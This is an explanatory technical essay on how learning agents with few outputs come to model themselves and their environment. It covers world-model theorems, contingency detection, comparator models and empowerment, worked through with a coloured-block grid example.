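# How learning agents with few outputs come to represent themselves and their environment

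## What counts as a narrow action channel, a self and an environment

A learning agent is a system that takes in observations, acts, and adjusts how it acts based on what happens next. Game-playing programs, robots that learn to walk and language models that operate a computer are all learning agents, and most of them take in far more information than they put out. A game-playing program may receive a full screen of pixels at every step but choose among only a few keys. A language model takes in thousands of words and outputs one word or piece of a word at a time. A narrow action channel is an output like these, with few options or few independent dimensions compared with what the agent observes.

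Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards), robotics, developmental psychology and philosophy of mind have asked what an agent with few outputs, such as a handful of keys, learns to represent. It might learn only which key to press in which situation. It might also learn how the world works, which parts of the world respond to the keys, or that one of the things on the screen is in effect the agent itself. An agent could learn any of these without the others, so they need separate definitions.

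### The loop, and a grid with four blocks

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe the interaction between agent and environment as a loop. At each time step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it is in a new state and receives a reward, a number whose total over time it learns to maximise. Often the agent gets only a partial view of the state, so its past matters too. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the history up to time t as h = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), a sequence of alternating observations and actions. A policy is the rule that turns this history, together with the task, into a probability for each possible action. In current systems it is usually a trained neural network.

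A controlled Markov process is a Markov decision process without the reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

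One example is a game on an 8 by 8 grid with four coloured blocks. The agent has five keys: up, down, left, right and stay. The red block moves one cell in the direction of the key unless something blocks it. The blue block moves one cell to the right at every step and re-enters on the left when it runs off the edge. The green block moves to a random neighbouring cell. The yellow block stays still until the red block runs into it, then slides one cell ahead if there is room. Blue and green pass through the other blocks. The agent gets no instructions, and the colours may change from game to game, so the colour the keys controlled in the last game may be the one that drifts in this one.

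A state of this little world is the position of all four blocks, about 16.5 million arrangements. Its transition function splits into three parts:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(red′, yellow′ | red, yellow, a) × P(blue′ | blue) × P(green′ | green)

The action a appears only in the first part. Red and yellow are therefore controllable factors, features whose next value depends on what the agent does, while blue and green are exogenous factors, which change in the same way whatever the agent does. Blue is perfectly predictable and green is not, but both are exogenous because the keys don't affect them. The keys affect yellow only when red is right beside it, so an agent that has never bumped into yellow has no evidence that it can move yellow.

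Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition function with bounded error, meaning that for every state, action and next state, the estimated probability is within some ε of the true one. Other researchers use the term much more loosely. Zhu, for example, includes models that learn from passive recordings and predict what comes next without taking an action as an input. The difference matters in the grid, where a predictor that never receives the keys can predict blue exactly and green as well as any predictor could, but can only predict red by guessing at the player's habits. From here on, "world model" means a model that takes the action as an input.

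A forward model predicts the sensory result of an action. If the agent observes the whole grid, its forward model and its world model are the same; if it observes only the nine cells around red, the forward model predicts those nine cells. An inverse model infers from two successive frames which key the player pressed. Blue and green don't help with this, so an inverse model can ignore them. It can't always infer the key, because with red against the left wall, "left" and "stay" produce the same frame. Zhu points out that these models and the policy are all conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and future observations. The policy is p(a | h), the forward model is p(o′ | h, a), and the inverse model is p(a | h, o′).

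### Where the agent ends

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto assign to the environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. This includes a robot's motors, linkages and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge". By this definition, the red block is part of the environment, because a wall can stop it. The agent is whatever chooses the keys, and it does not appear on the grid.

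The boundary between agent and environment also moves with the task. In Sutton and Barto's driving example, the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, tyre torques, or choices of where to go. Another of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans with an arm and a gripper. Its learning agent has three actions (search, wait and recharge), and other software controls the arm and gripper. So the same machine can have a wide action channel or a very narrow one, depending on which part of it we call the agent.

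### Measuring how narrow a channel is

One measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options at each step, expressed in bits. Five keys give log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This is the most the agent's choice can convey, since an agent that always presses "right" conveys nothing by it. It does not measure the choice's effects; empowerment measures how much of a choice shows up in what the agent later observes. The other measure counts independent dimensions, which are the quantities the agent can set separately at the same moment.

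A humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints shows why we need to count both options and dimensions. Its commands are continuous, so the number of options depends on how finely we divide each joint's range. With three settings per joint (back, hold, forward), the robot has 3²⁹ options, or about 46 bits. With 256 settings per joint, it has 232 bits, but still 29 dimensions. A language model has many options but makes only one choice at each step. It picks a token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 100,000, which gives at most 16.6 bits.

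| Agent | Options per step | Bits per step, at most | Independent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with five keys | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Humanoid, 29 joints, three settings each | about 69 trillion | 46 | 29 |
| Humanoid, 29 joints, 256 settings each | 2²³² | 232 | 29 |
| Language model, 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 |

"Narrow" also implies a comparison with the agent's input, but the ratio of input to output separates the cases less well than the absolute numbers in the table. In the puzzle games of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a frame is a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, or up to 16,384 bits, and a game that offers only the five keys accepts 2.3 bits in reply, a ratio of about 7,000 to 1. A humanoid with one ordinary camera (640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits each) receives over seven million bits per image, so by this ratio even the version with 232 bits of output is narrower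 than the game. Raw pixels are highly redundant, and nearly every agent with a camera looks narrow by this measure.

Neither measure determines an agent's reach, which is the set of states it can bring about by some sequence of actions. An agent that presses one of five keys twenty times can produce about 95 trillion different sequences, more than the coarse humanoid's options at a single step. A narrow channel slows an agent down but often limits it little otherwise. A wide channel doesn't guarantee a large reach either, since a humanoid bolted to the floor of an empty room has 29 action dimensions but can bring about little more than its own postures.

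An agent's reach depends on what its channel connects to. A language model has the same 16.6 bits per step whether its text goes only to a screen or the model runs inside a harness (software that gives it memory, tools and a procedure for acting), but the harness may let it delete files or send money.

Mathematicians have a related property for whole environments. An environment is "communicating", in the definition that Richens and colleagues adopt, if some finite sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The grid with four blocks is not communicating. Once red has pushed yellow against a wall, the player cannot bring yellow back to the middle, because red would have to stand outside the grid to push it. Even a communicating environment may contain states that the agent can only wait for. For example, a player who wants blue in the third column can press "stay" until blue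 gets there but cannot make it go there.

### Three things called a self-model

Roboticists usually use "self" to mean a model of the body. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to the "body schema" of neurology, a representation of the body's structure and position. Animals and robots build it from touch, vision and proprioception (the sensing of one's own joints and muscles) and use it to guide movement. For the humanoid, it would include the length of its forearm and where its hand is when the elbow is at 40 degrees.

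Knowing which object is oneself is a separate problem. The player of the grid sees four blocks and has to work out which one the keys control. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a very similar human case, the computer mouse and its pointer. They report that the body schema cannot take in the pointer because it is not continuous with the body, though the link between action and effect can still change how a person represents the space around the body. They also separate the sense of agency (being the one who causes an action) from the sense of ownership (being the one who undergoes an experience). For an artificial agent, it is safer to use this distinction only in its functional sense. If an outside force moved the red block, a good model would still mark red as the player's block but would not attribute the movement to the keys.

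The remaining sense of "self" concerns the agent's own outputs and internal states. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes metacognition as, roughly, the ability to model one's own cognition. An agent on the grid would have a little of this ability if it could predict which key it was going to press or how likely it was to fail. A world model, P(s′ | s, a), doesn't give the agent this ability, because it takes the action as given and contains nothing about which action the policy would choose. Having a policy isn't enough either, since an agent can choose an action without being able to predict that choice. A language model has no limbs and often no object on a screen, so the question of whether it has a self-model most often arises in this sense.

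Sources also differ on what "embodiment" means. Zhu uses it for the interface, meaning the observations and actions available to an agent. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) count a system as embodied if it has learned a model of how its outputs change its next inputs. The model must capture at least some regular effects, and the system must use it for perception or control. A physical body isn't necessary, so a system that controls a virtual avatar can qualify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates this idea in terms of distinguishing changes caused by the system from changes caused by the world.

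Butlin and colleagues were looking for indicators of consciousness, but their definition can be used without taking a view on consciousness. They class AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an agent without a body, even though it planned with a model of what would follow from its moves. An opponent's move may affect every input AlphaGo receives, whereas turning one's head changes the view directly and in a regular way. A player of the grid with five keys would plausibly meet the definition by learning what the keys do to red and using this to tell red's movements from blue's.

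### What would count as evidence

If an agent plays the grid well, the weakest internal evidence that it has a model of its own effects is that the information can be decoded from its network. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small model that reads a given fact out of the network's activations, and checks how often the probe is right. The strength of this evidence depends on the fact. The position of the red block is visible in the picture, so finding it inside the network shows little. Which block the keys control is a better target when the colours change between games, because no single frame contains the answer and the network has to combine keys and movements over several steps. The probe may still be combining some of this information itself, so a researcher should run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

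A stricter standard is that the agent uses the information. Butlin and colleagues describe a recurrent network that has learned by reinforcement to control a virtual body. Someone could know its architecture, its training and its success at the task without knowing whether it relies on a learned model of how outputs affect inputs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise separates a system that is merely subject to regular links between action and sensation from one that has learned and uses them. Signs that a system does so would include anticipating an action's effects and reacting when the usual link breaks.

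An experimenter could swap "left" and "right" mid-game and measure how quickly the agent adapts. Quick adaptation is some evidence that the agent represents which block it controls, but a policy trained on many such swaps might just have learned to reverse its keys whenever things get worse. A stronger test is to overwrite whatever in the network marks red as the player's block so that it marks blue instead, and see whether the agent's key presses change to match.

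The last standard is separation, which means that the agent represents what it controls separately from the rest of the world. Neither separation nor use implies the other. For example, a network may keep a separate record of the player's block that its policy ignores. To test for separation, an experimenter can alter the part of the network that represents red's position and check that the predictions for red change while those for blue don't.

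An agent could pass the other tests and fail this one. For example, its world model could be a lookup table with about 83 million rows, one for each combination of block arrangement and key. Each row would list the probabilities of what comes next. The model would be perfect, and the agent could plan with it flawlessly. Someone could work out that the keys control red and not blue by comparing the rows for different keys, but no entry in the table records this.

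## Theorems on the world model that a capable agent must have

An agent that plays well might have a world model or only many good habits. One way to find out is to probe its network. Another is to prove that no agent can perform above some level without a world model. Anyone who observed an agent performing above that level could then conclude that it has a world model without examining its network.

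### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. They drew the corollary that a brain that regulates well enough to survive must learn by forming models of its environment.

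The proof supports a much weaker claim. Richens and colleagues point out that it concerns a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable the environment's state is). Under several strong assumptions, it shows only that such a regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as the model.

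But the mapping can be constant. Suppose the task on the grid is to keep the red block in the left-hand column, where it starts. Always pressing "left" does this perfectly. The supposed model is then a single key press, which contains no information about blue or green, or even about which row red is in.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". In their replacement theorem, an agent counts as a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can read the internal states of any such agent as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, and that these beliefs change consistently as sensory input arrives.

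This version needs very few assumptions, but the beliefs may be trivial. An observer could credit the agent that always presses "left" with a single belief, that red is somewhere in the left column, which never needs updating. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They hold that the observer imposes the model on the system, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. This view accounts for the many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their jobs without any apparent model, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular agent has learned anything.

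Control engineers have a stricter relative of the theorem, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) summarises it for linear systems whose rules don't change over time. If a controller is to keep working when the details of the machine shift slightly, it must model an exogenous factor by containing a copy of the dynamics behind the outside signals that disturb the machine. For example, a cruise control that holds its speed exactly on any constant slope needs a component that adds up past errors, and a controller that cancels a steady vibration needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

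Extending the internal model principle beyond linear systems takes further assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Capucci and colleagues, 2025) connects the principle to beliefs, but according to Virgo and colleagues, this result holds only if the controller can fully observe what it controls.

### Competence at many goals

A single task may require very little knowledge, which is why always pressing "left" can count as good regulation. Richens and colleagues instead require competence at many goals in the same environment. An agent that can bring red to any cell on request, in any order, has far fewer ways to succeed without knowing how its environment works.

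The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that it is communicating (every state can be reached from every other). They also assume that the agent observes the whole state and never randomises. The grid with four blocks isn't communicating, but a smaller grid with only red and blue qualifies if blue is always in the same row. It has 64 × 8 = 512 states. To make it less trivial, suppose the keys are unreliable, so that "right" moves red with some probability P and otherwise leaves it where it is.

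A goal in this framework is a set of desired states or actions together with a time, which can be now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, such as "get red to the top right corner, then press 'stay', then get red back to the centre". The number of goals in a sequence is its depth, n. Sequences joined by "or" also make a goal, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

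Competence has one more parameter, the failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and an agent with δ = 0.4 succeeds at least 60% as often as a perfect one. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, on its own, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

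|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P on the right is short for P(s′ | s, a). If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, competence up to depth 51 fixes P to within 0.10, and competence up to depth 201 fixes it to within 0.05. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as a perfect one (δ = 0.99) still reveals P to within 0.10 if it keeps this up to depth 5,001.

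The bound is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible, so the policy determines those probabilities exactly. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01, perfect play up to depth 201 determines P only to within about 0.01, an error as large as P itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

### How a choice between two keys reveals a probability

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose an experimenter wants to know P for one particular state, with red near the centre and blue in its first column. She gives the agent a goal with two branches:

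- Press "right" now. Then go to the chosen state, press "right", see whether red moves, and come back, for twenty trials in all. Red must move **at most** k times.
- Press "left" now. Then carry out the same twenty trials. Red must move **more than** k times.

The agent can't influence how the trials turn out, and it can always return to the chosen state eventually because every state is reachable, so its best chance of success depends only on the branch it takes. The number of times red moves, X, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in twenty tosses of a biased coin. The first branch succeeds with probability Pr(X ≤ k) and the second with probability Pr(X > k). The agent's first key press commits it to a branch, and a competent agent chooses the one more likely to succeed.

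The experimenter then repeats the question with different values of k. Suppose the true value of P is 0.7. When k is 13, "more than 13" is likelier (61% against 39%), so a perfect agent presses "left". When k is 14, "at most 14" is likelier (58% against 42%), so it presses "right". The agent switches at the median of X, which is 14, and the experimenter estimates P as (14 − ½)/20 = 0.675. Twenty trials make a goal of depth 41, since each trial adds two steps to the sequence and the first key press adds one. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.4, it could switch at 13, 14 or 15, which gives estimates between 0.625 and 0.725.

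Each answer gives the experimenter one bit, so she can find this probability in about five questions by halving the remaining range of k each time. Repeating this for every state, key and outcome gives her the whole transition function. Two actions are therefore enough, and the number of actions doesn't appear in the error bound. The theorem requires that the agent can reach every state, and it also depends on the range of goals the agent can handle.

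An agent with fewer actions needs a smaller model, because the model only has to cover the actions that exist. With five keys, the small grid has 512 × 5 = 2,560 rows of predictions, and with fifty keys it would have 25,600. But each row describes the whole next state, including blue, so the theorem still requires a capable agent to model the things it can't control.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only a small family of these goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplifies this family. In the original proof, the goal "red moves 14 times out of 20" covers 38,760 orders of success and failure. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as "red moves r times in a row or fails to move s times in a row". The best chances of achieving these alternatives are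 Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ, respectively.

With P = 0.7, a perfect agent chooses three moves in a row (34%) over one failure (30%), but one failure over four moves in a row (24%). These two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, if δ is below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

These goals are still odd, and few developers train agents on anything like them. The theorem also applies only to agents that take a goal as an input. A program that learns to maximise the score of one game has no such input, so an experimenter can't give it these goals, and the theorem implies nothing about what it must have learned.

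### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure, with questions much like those of Cifuentes. Their environment had 20 states, five actions and randomly generated transition probabilities, with at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random action, with ten agents for each amount of experience. Then they estimated the transition function from the agents' choices alone.

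The average error was 0.171 with 500 steps of experience and goals up to depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and goals up to depth 600. It fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

However, these agents were built to be model-based. Each one learned an explicit transition model from its random steps and planned with it, and the procedure recovered that model without looking inside the agent. For the most experienced agents, goals deeper than 100 barely reduced the error (0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600), presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own mistakes about their environment. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but not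 that an agent built without a model will form one. Support for that claim comes from the theorem and from studies of trained networks, some of which have found planning inside the networks.

### Immediate goals, random policies and partial observation

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no world model if it only ever has to hit a target at the very next step. Such an agent only has to know the best key for each state and each set of targets. All of its choices would still be optimal in a world where every key had the same effect, whatever the transition probabilities were, so its policy puts no limit on any of those probabilities.

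Random policies do reveal a world model, but less accurately. An agent that tosses a coin at every either-or question succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below one half. With m trials, which make a goal of depth 2m + 1, the error is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For P = 0.5 the two bounds compare as follows.

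| Depth | Failure rate δ | Error bound, deterministic policy | Error bound, random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 51 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 201 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 201 | 0.6 | 0.08 | none |

In the rows with δ = 0, the gap comes from the proof method, since a perfect agent can randomise only when both branches are equally good. In the other rows, part of the gap is real, because an imperfect agent can mix the two branches instead of working out which is better.

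Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that don't observe the whole state. The result seems too strong, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, even if the agent can't see them, and have no time limit. After its first key press, the agent can press keys at random and will eventually carry out all twenty trials, though it may reach a goal without being able to tell. Only the first key press requires knowledge, and a blind agent would have to get that knowledge from something other than its observations, such as the rewards it received in training.

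Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could perform perfectly and know nothing about the world behind its observations. He also acknowledges that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The extension is mathematically sound, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about agents that see only part of their world and must infer the rest.

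In some worlds, even a very poor sensor can be enough for an agent to learn the structure of its environment. Weinstein and colleagues consider environments without chance and a robot that tries every possible sequence of motor commands. The robot treats two sequences as leading to the same place unless some continuation would make its sensor readings differ. Suppose red is alone on the grid, the keys work reliably, and the agent's only sensor is a light that comes on when red is in the top left corner. If two sequences leave red in different cells, some further key presses will bring it to the corner from one cell and not from the other. Once the agent has merged all the sequences it can't tell apart in this way, it has exactly 64 internal states, connected in the same way as the 64 cells.

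Weinstein and colleagues conclude that a robot may need only enough proprioception to recognise one position of its body in order to represent the whole space of positions it can take. This is possible in principle, but no robot could carry out the merging as it stands, because it runs over an infinite tree of command sequences.

### What follows for the self

The transition function leaves out some causes. Suppose the game also has a pink block that always moves together with red. Either the keys move red and pink copies it, or the keys move pink and red copies it. The transition function is the same in both cases. But if someone freezes pink, red keeps moving in the first case and stops in the second.

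An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) deals with this kind of change. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which is a model of which variables influence which. They point out that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in an unchanged environment. An agent could therefore be perfect at every goal in the game with two linked blocks without being able to tell which block the keys move directly.

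The transition function contains the effects of the agent's own actions, which are what the agent most needs to tell itself apart from its environment. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the theorem that Richens and colleagues do not draw. Anyone who has P(s′ | s, a) can work out which factors are controllable by comparing the predictions for different keys, as with the lookup table for the four-block grid. So the policy of any agent that meets the theorem's conditions contains enough information to separate the player's block from the other one. Weak effects could be missed, though. If each estimated probability can be off by 0.05, two keys that change the probability of an outcome by amounts less than 0.10 apart may look the same.

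It doesn't follow that the agent represents this separation. The experimenter computes it with an algorithm that the agent may not have. The policy could be an enormous table that lists a key for every combination of history and goal. If its entries were good enough, the theorem would apply and the experimenter could recover the full transition function. Yet the table would contain no predictions, and nothing in it would mark red as the block that the keys control. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Poor performance doesn't prove that the model is missing either, since an agent may know its environment well but plan badly.

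How much of the agent itself the theorem could cover depends on what counts as the environment. Sutton and Barto count a robot's arms and motors as part of the environment, so a robot that met the theorem's conditions would need a world model that includes its own body. It would not need a model of its own outputs, since that isn't part of a world model.

The theorem doesn't cover the version of the grid in which the colours change between games. In that version, the state includes which colour the keys control, but the agent can't see this and no key press can change it. Cifuentes's extension doesn't cover it either, because it drops the requirement of full observation but still requires every state to be reachable from every other. At the start of a new game, even the best possible agent couldn't reliably answer a question about what "right" does to red. It would first have to press some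 keys and watch what moved.

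## How an agent can tell its own effects from other changes

A player who doesn't know which block the keys control can find out by pressing keys and watching which block responds. The player is looking for a contingency, a statistical dependence of what an agent observes on what it has just done. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "contingency awareness", which goes back to work by Watson in 1966, for an agent's recognition that it controls some of what happens around it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, human infants soon after birth pick up contingencies between what they see and what they feel of their own bodies.

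### Matching movements to key presses

Suppose the grid has eight blocks and the keys control one of them. At every step, each of the other seven moves one cell in one of four directions, chosen at random. The player knows what the four direction keys do, and no block is near a wall. After each key press, the player crosses out every block that didn't move in the direction of that key.

The player's own block always matches the key presses. A block that moves at random matches one press with probability 1/4, whichever key the player chose, and matches k presses in a row with probability 1/4ᵏ. The expected number of false matches among the seven random blocks is therefore 7/4ᵏ, which is 1.75 after one press, 0.44 after two and 0.11 after three. After three presses, the chance that any of the seven still matches is about 10%. Even with a hundred random blocks, five presses reduce the expected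 number of false matches to about 0.1.

An agent with fewer outputs can still identify its own effects, but more slowly. If the player loses two of the keys and the blocks slide only left and right, the expected number of false matches after k presses becomes 7/2ᵏ, so it takes six presses to get down to 0.11. That is twice as many as before, because each press conveys one bit instead of two.

If the player doesn't know what the keys do, the first press of each key only shows how every block moved that time, and the test begins when the player presses the same key again. Using a single key would require only one extra press, but a player who only presses "right" can't rule out a block that drifts right at every step.

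Trained agents face the same problem. Choi and colleagues locate the controllable part of an Atari game's screen by checking which parts help an inverse model infer the agent's action. In *Freeway*, for instance, the agent controls a chicken but not the cars it has to avoid. Choi and colleagues note that training is difficult because the agent's policy may settle on a few actions, the data shift as the policy changes, and some actions have no effect, such as those taken mid-jump.

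### Noise, delay and copies

Suppose a key moves the player's block in the right direction only 70% of the time and otherwise in one of the other three directions at random. A single mismatch no longer rules a block out, so the player has to count how often each block's movement matches the key. After twelve presses, the expected number of random movers that match at least as often as the player's own block is down to 0.11. Identification is impossible only if the block moves in a completely random direction whatever the key, and then the player doesn't control it in any useful sense.

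Delay adds possibilities to check. If the effect of a key could appear immediately or up to nine steps later, each of the seven random movers has ten ways to match by coincidence, and the expected number of false matches after k presses is 70/4ᵏ. Five presses are still enough, but the player has to wait for their effects and remember each press until its effect appears. An agent whose memory is shorter than the delay will never find the link, however many keys it presses. *Mega-Reward* (2019) criticises earlier methods for finding only what the agent controls directly, although an action's effect may take an unknown number of steps to arrive. An inverse model that is given two successive frames, like that of Choi and colleagues, cannot detect an effect that first appears in a third.

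A block that copies the player's block is much harder to rule out. If pink copies red's moves nine times in ten and moves at random otherwise, it matches each key press with probability 0.925, and the player needs about 28 presses to reduce the chance that pink matches them all to 0.11. If pink copies red perfectly and without delay, no number of presses will rule it out.

In one sense the player hasn't made a mistake, because the keys do determine where pink goes, which makes pink a controllable factor too. Contingency detection finds everything that responds to the agent's actions, but it doesn't identify which of those things is the agent. To work that out, the player needs something that affects the two blocks differently, such as a wall that stops red but not pink.

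### Comparing predictions with sensations

Once an agent has learned what its actions do, it can use this knowledge to tell which changes it is causing from moment to moment. A well-known account in neuroscience of how people might do this is the comparator model. As Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, a person has a goal, such as turning on a light, and an inverse model works out a motor command that should achieve it. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts what the person will perceive. If perception matches the prediction, the person has a sense of having caused the event, and this sense weakens as the mismatch grows.

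The idea of an efference copy is older than the comparator model, and *Beyond the “urge to move”* credits it to von Holst. The review *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system would need predictions because it is slow to respond to errors if it only compares its goal with incoming sensations. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes how predictions also let the brain dampen sensations it causes itself.

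Suppose red is in column 3 of the grid and the player presses "right". The forward model predicts column 4. If red turns up in column 5, something else must have pushed it one cell further. Subtracting the predicted column from the actual one shows whether there was an outside influence and how large it was.

To tell whether it caused a change, the agent has to compare the forward model's predictions for different keys, as well as check them against what happens. The predictions for different keys differ for red but not for blue. Checking for a match is not enough, because a forward model that covers the whole grid predicts blue's steady drift perfectly, so its prediction error for blue is always zero. *The Forward Model* reasonably describes the prediction error as zero when a person's own action causes an event, but the error can also be zero when something else causes it.

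It is also unclear how much the comparator explains about people. *The Forward Model* argues that it explains only a low-level feeling of agency, and that explicit judgements also draw on context and beliefs. A rival theory, apparent mental causation, does not rely on motor signals. In this theory, people infer that they caused an action when it follows a matching intention.

Schreiner and colleagues tested the comparator model against a simpler possibility, that people compare what they perceive with their goal, without using a prediction. In each of two experiments, 16 participants moved a pen on a tablet to hit a target on a screen, with their arm covered and the cursor invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes wrong. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible they felt for the colour.

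People rated themselves as highly responsible when the target turned green and less so when it turned red, and whether their movement had really hit the target made little or no difference. This held even for movements that missed by up to 120 pixels, twice the width of the target. These results conflict with the comparator model, under which someone whose movement missed should feel less responsible for a green target, because the forward model would have predicted a miss.

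The results are strong, but people may simply like to take credit for success, which would produce the same pattern. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also don't know whether participants noticed their own errors. An earlier experiment by Sato and Yasuda partly conflicts with these results. People who pressed the wrong key felt less in control if the key also made an unusual tone, which suggests that predictions matter. Schreiner and colleagues reply that this experiment left out errors that participants hadn't noticed.

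These findings concern what people feel, and people can feel responsible for things they didn't do. Comparing outcomes with goals would be a poor method for an artificial agent that needs to know what it caused. If the player wanted red in the corner and the wind blew it there, the player would conclude that its key presses had put the red there. A comparator that used predictions, including predictions for the keys the player didn't press, would avoid this mistake.

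Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, built a computational model of the sense of control, the degree to which an agent's actions go as it expects. Their simulated agent has two layers. The lower layer controls movements and evaluates how well it predicted their effects. The upper layer chooses strategies and holds a belief about how well its control is working. Both layers weight prediction errors by precision, roughly how reliable the predictions are.

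In the grid, precision matters because it determines how strongly a failed key press suggests interference. If a key fails once in a hundred presses, a failure carries 6.6 bits of surprise (−log₂ 0.01) and is good evidence that something has interfered. If the key fails three times in ten, a failure carries only 1.7 bits, and the agent should mostly ignore it. In simulations with predictable and unpredictable situations, Kahl and colleagues found that appropriate weighting was important and that the sense of control could help provide it. They do not present the model as an account of subjective experience.

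### Empowerment

The comparator works on single events. Empowerment, by contrast, measures how much control an agent has in a given situation, whatever it then does with it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat the path from an agent's actions through the world and back to its sensors as a communication channel, through which the agent sends messages to itself. For n steps, empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

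E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions that starts at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the reading gives about the sequence. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing sequences at random, so empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's habits. Empowerment is zero if every sequence has the same effect on the sensors. Control that the agent can't perceive doesn't count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the result, although a neurosurgeon sees it.

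In a world without chance, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, and empowerment, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart after n steps. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv work this out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* for an agent that has the same five keys as the player, sees its own position and moves on an endless grid. This agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. The same reasoning gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells for an agent in a corner, where walls block two directions.

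| Steps | Cells in reach, open cell | Empowerment, open cell | Cells in reach, corner | Empowerment, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 10 | 3.32 bits |

Three key presses, with five keys to choose from each time, make 125 possible sequences, or about 7 bits of choice. The final cell reflects only 4.64 of these bits in open space and 3.32 in the corner, because many sequences end in the same cell.

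Noise also reduces empowerment. Four reliable direction keys give a capacity of 2 bits per press, but the keys that work 70% of the time give only 0.64 bits. This capacity roughly determines how many presses the search among eight blocks takes. The player needed three presses at 2 bits each, six at 1 bit and twelve at 0.64 bits.

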